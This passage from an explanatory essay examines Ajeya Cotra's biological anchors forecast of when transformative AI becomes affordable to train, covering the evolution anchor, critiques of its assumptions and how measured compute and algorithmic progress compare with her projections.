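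For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ creatures alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP/s per creature, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The per-creature figure is about the level of a nematode, a tiny worm. She uses worms because there are so many of them. Today's nematodes together do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, compared with about 7 × 10²⁴ for seven billion human brains, and for most of that time there were few or no humans.

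Cotra also adjusted the anchors because nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. The most compute-intensive run of 2019, AlphaStar's, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, and Cotra thought companies would have spent much more if they had expected a transformative model in return. She therefore gave no probability to values below 10²³ FLOP, left the probability of values above 10²⁷ unchanged, and reduced the probability of those in between on a sliding scale, so that 10²⁵ kept half its weight. This removed about 30 per cent of the probability in the lifetime anchor, raising its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and about 10 per cent in the short-horizon anchor. The other anchors hardly changed.

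A gradual discount makes sense because nobody had yet tried a training run of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies might have missed an opportunity. Companies have since tried much of that range. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers in 2025 also had better methods, so their failure to produce a transformative model at that scale is stronger evidence than the same failure in 2020 would have been.

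Cotra combined these requirements with projections of falling chip prices, rising budgets and better methods to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. She put the probability at 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Methods that researchers may not have

The brain shows that a certain amount of computation can produce human-level intelligence, but not how to produce it. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes Jennifer Lin's argument that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. Signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards through complicated circuits, and the wiring changes during an animal's life. If intelligence depends on such features, training a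 conventional network for longer may never produce it. Lin adds that nobody knows how to define the larger space well enough for a computer to search it. Yudkowsky similarly objects that new paradigms make the old ones irrelevant, but he expects a new paradigm to bring transformative AI sooner, while Lin thinks the necessary breakthroughs could take well over 30 years.

Cotra leaves a 10 per cent probability for "none of these". She could understand someone choosing 25 per cent, but didn't see how anyone would defend 50. Her main reason is that neural networks already do things that animals evolved to do, with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's training run took less computation than evolution performed in one second. By the standard of the evolution anchor, it should have been no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons.

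This is good evidence that training can be much more efficient than evolution for skills such as recognising objects or controlling movement. It is weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly, which Cotra thinks a transformative model needs and which the models of 2020 did poorly. The choice also has a large effect on the forecast. Raising "none of these" to 50 per cent, with the other anchors kept in proportion, lowers the chance of affording a transformative model by 2050 from 47 to 26 per cent. The chance by 2100 falls to 43 per cent, so there is no median date this century, whatever the brain's computing power.

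### What a rerun of evolution leaves out

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. A computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate a world in which animals find food and avoid predators. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of how much extra computation this would take, and these vary even more than Cotra's anchors.

At the low end, Nuño Sempere suggested Minecraft or a model of the Earth's atmosphere as a stand-in for the environment. Running either for a billion years at full hardware capacity would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a negligible addition to 10⁴¹ FLOP. But a single copy of Minecraft can't hold 10²¹ worms. If every creature needed as much computation as one copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. At the high end, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating molecules. At one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and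 Schmidt consider much too low, this would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

Ege Erdil instead estimated how much computation the energy reaching the Earth could have powered over a billion years. He started with the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, made rough allowances for waste, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or of a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. They prefer the last figure as an upper limit. But they point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as it does with molecules. A computer might therefore need more than 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP to imitate living things, even if living things did less computing than that.

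Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. People can only ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve on a planet where it did, so one success is weak evidence of how many attempts it usually takes. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude. But the correction may be unnecessary if all the relevant abilities appeared in the last ten million years, because improbable steps are about 300 million years apart in the model he used.

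Other considerations suggest that the task would take less computation. Natural populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, which is larger than an efficient search would need, and many animals died by accident regardless of their abilities. Researchers could use fewer creatures and test them directly on the skills they wanted. Cotra chose not to lower the anchor for this, partly to offset computation she had left out.

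The disagreement covers some 20 orders of magnitude, but moving the evolution anchor further up hardly affects Cotra's median, because the anchor has a weight of 10 per cent and most of its probability is already above 10³⁵ FLOP. The disagreement matters more for estimating the most compute that transformative AI could require.

### An upper limit or a best guess?

Almost nobody expects developers to build transformative AI in the way the anchors describe. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts that it probably won't come from one giant training run that learns the hardest tasks by trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money, data and research that make later systems more general. He also accepts that suitable training data could be harder to get than compute, and that a breakthrough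 could make the giant runs unnecessary.

Karnofsky still finds the anchors useful for narrowing the range of reasonable dates. On Cotra's trends, developers could afford most of the training runs she considers by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he puts the probability that it will have at about 50 per cent. By 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed, and he raises the probability to two in three. He gives a probability of at least 10 per cent for arrival by 2036.

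Such an upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive method would work and the trends continue. This way of estimating also gives no firm lower limit because, apart from Cotra's discount for runs that companies could already afford, it doesn't rule out someone finding a method next year that needs less computation.

### How the forecast has fared

The anchors are hard to check, but a lot of evidence about the trends has accumulated over six years. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about several of these trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) puts their median answers into Cotra's model, which moves her median date from 2050 to about 2090.

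Most of the difference came from spending and chip prices. The superforecasters expected the cost of the most expensive training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every two to two and a half years. They expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million by 2024, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar noted in 2023 that the superforecasters' figure was already wrong. Cotra's was much closer, since Grok 4's training run in 2025 would cost about $960 million at the October 2026 rental price, or hundreds of millions on chips the company owned. The superforecasters expected methods to improve slightly faster than Cotra did. The tournament had no question about the compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020, so both dates use Cotra's distribution.

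Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) identifies a different error as the important one, which was underestimating how fast methods would improve. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's extension of Cotra's model with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which counts better methods as extra FLOP, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than they had assumed, partly because companies trained each model for longer. Methods improved threefold a year, where Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold, and this accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap in logarithmic terms.

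Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She lengthened the AlexNet study's 16-month halving time to two or three years, but that was only a small part of the mistake. Even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold progress a year, would have been far too slow.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3's training compute, about 10²³ FLOP, to Cotra's median of 10³⁵ as twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, developers cover it in

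12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

and at 10.7-fold a year in about 12. Starting in 2020, they would arrive in 2042 or 2032. Cotra's own date was later than either because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Her long-run assumptions for methods, prices and budgets multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, at which rate the distance takes 31 years.

The same calculation for each anchor shows how much the rate matters:

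| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (10²⁸) | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome (3 × 10³³) | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the evolution anchor comes only nine years after the short-horizon anchor, although it needs ten billion times as much compute.

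The later dates assume that growth continues at the same pace. If the largest run keeps growing 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it will take about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2032. Even if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, renting them for that run would cost roughly $1 trillion. The threefold figure for methods is also uncertain. Epoch AI attributes it to better data as well as better training techniques, and other estimates range from twofold to more than twentyfold a year.

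Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggested in 2022 that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for the trends but wide distributions for the anchors. She therefore treated the rate of progress as nearly certain, and her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

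### The starting difficulty

The comparison with Epoch AI's measurements tests how fast the difficulty has fallen, but not whether it was 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches current expectations. But according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the compute requirements in Davidson's model and in GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both come from Cotra's method. Their agreement with Cotra about the starting point is therefore not independent evidence for it.

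METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. Alexander confuses the two when he treats METR's results as some evidence about Cotra's anchors. Since models can already do tasks that take people hours but are not yet transformative, he rules out the short-horizon anchor and doubts that AI will need to plan over years. But if a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, then training with quick feedback has taught it to do longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

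The lifetime anchor has been tested more directly. By the measured trend, developers passed 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute around 2025, and economic growth is nowhere near ten times faster than before. This is evidence against the anchor's median, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's economic effects could take years to appear and the anchor also includes much higher values. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, and the trend hasn't yet reached the anchors that determine her median.

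Even if someone trained a transformative model, we would need to know how fast methods had improved to calculate the starting difficulty. Suppose the training took 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. That would be equivalent to 6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods if methods had improved threefold a year, or 10³⁸ if they had improved tenfold a year. Cotra's median would be more than a hundred times too high in the first case and a thousand times too low in the second.
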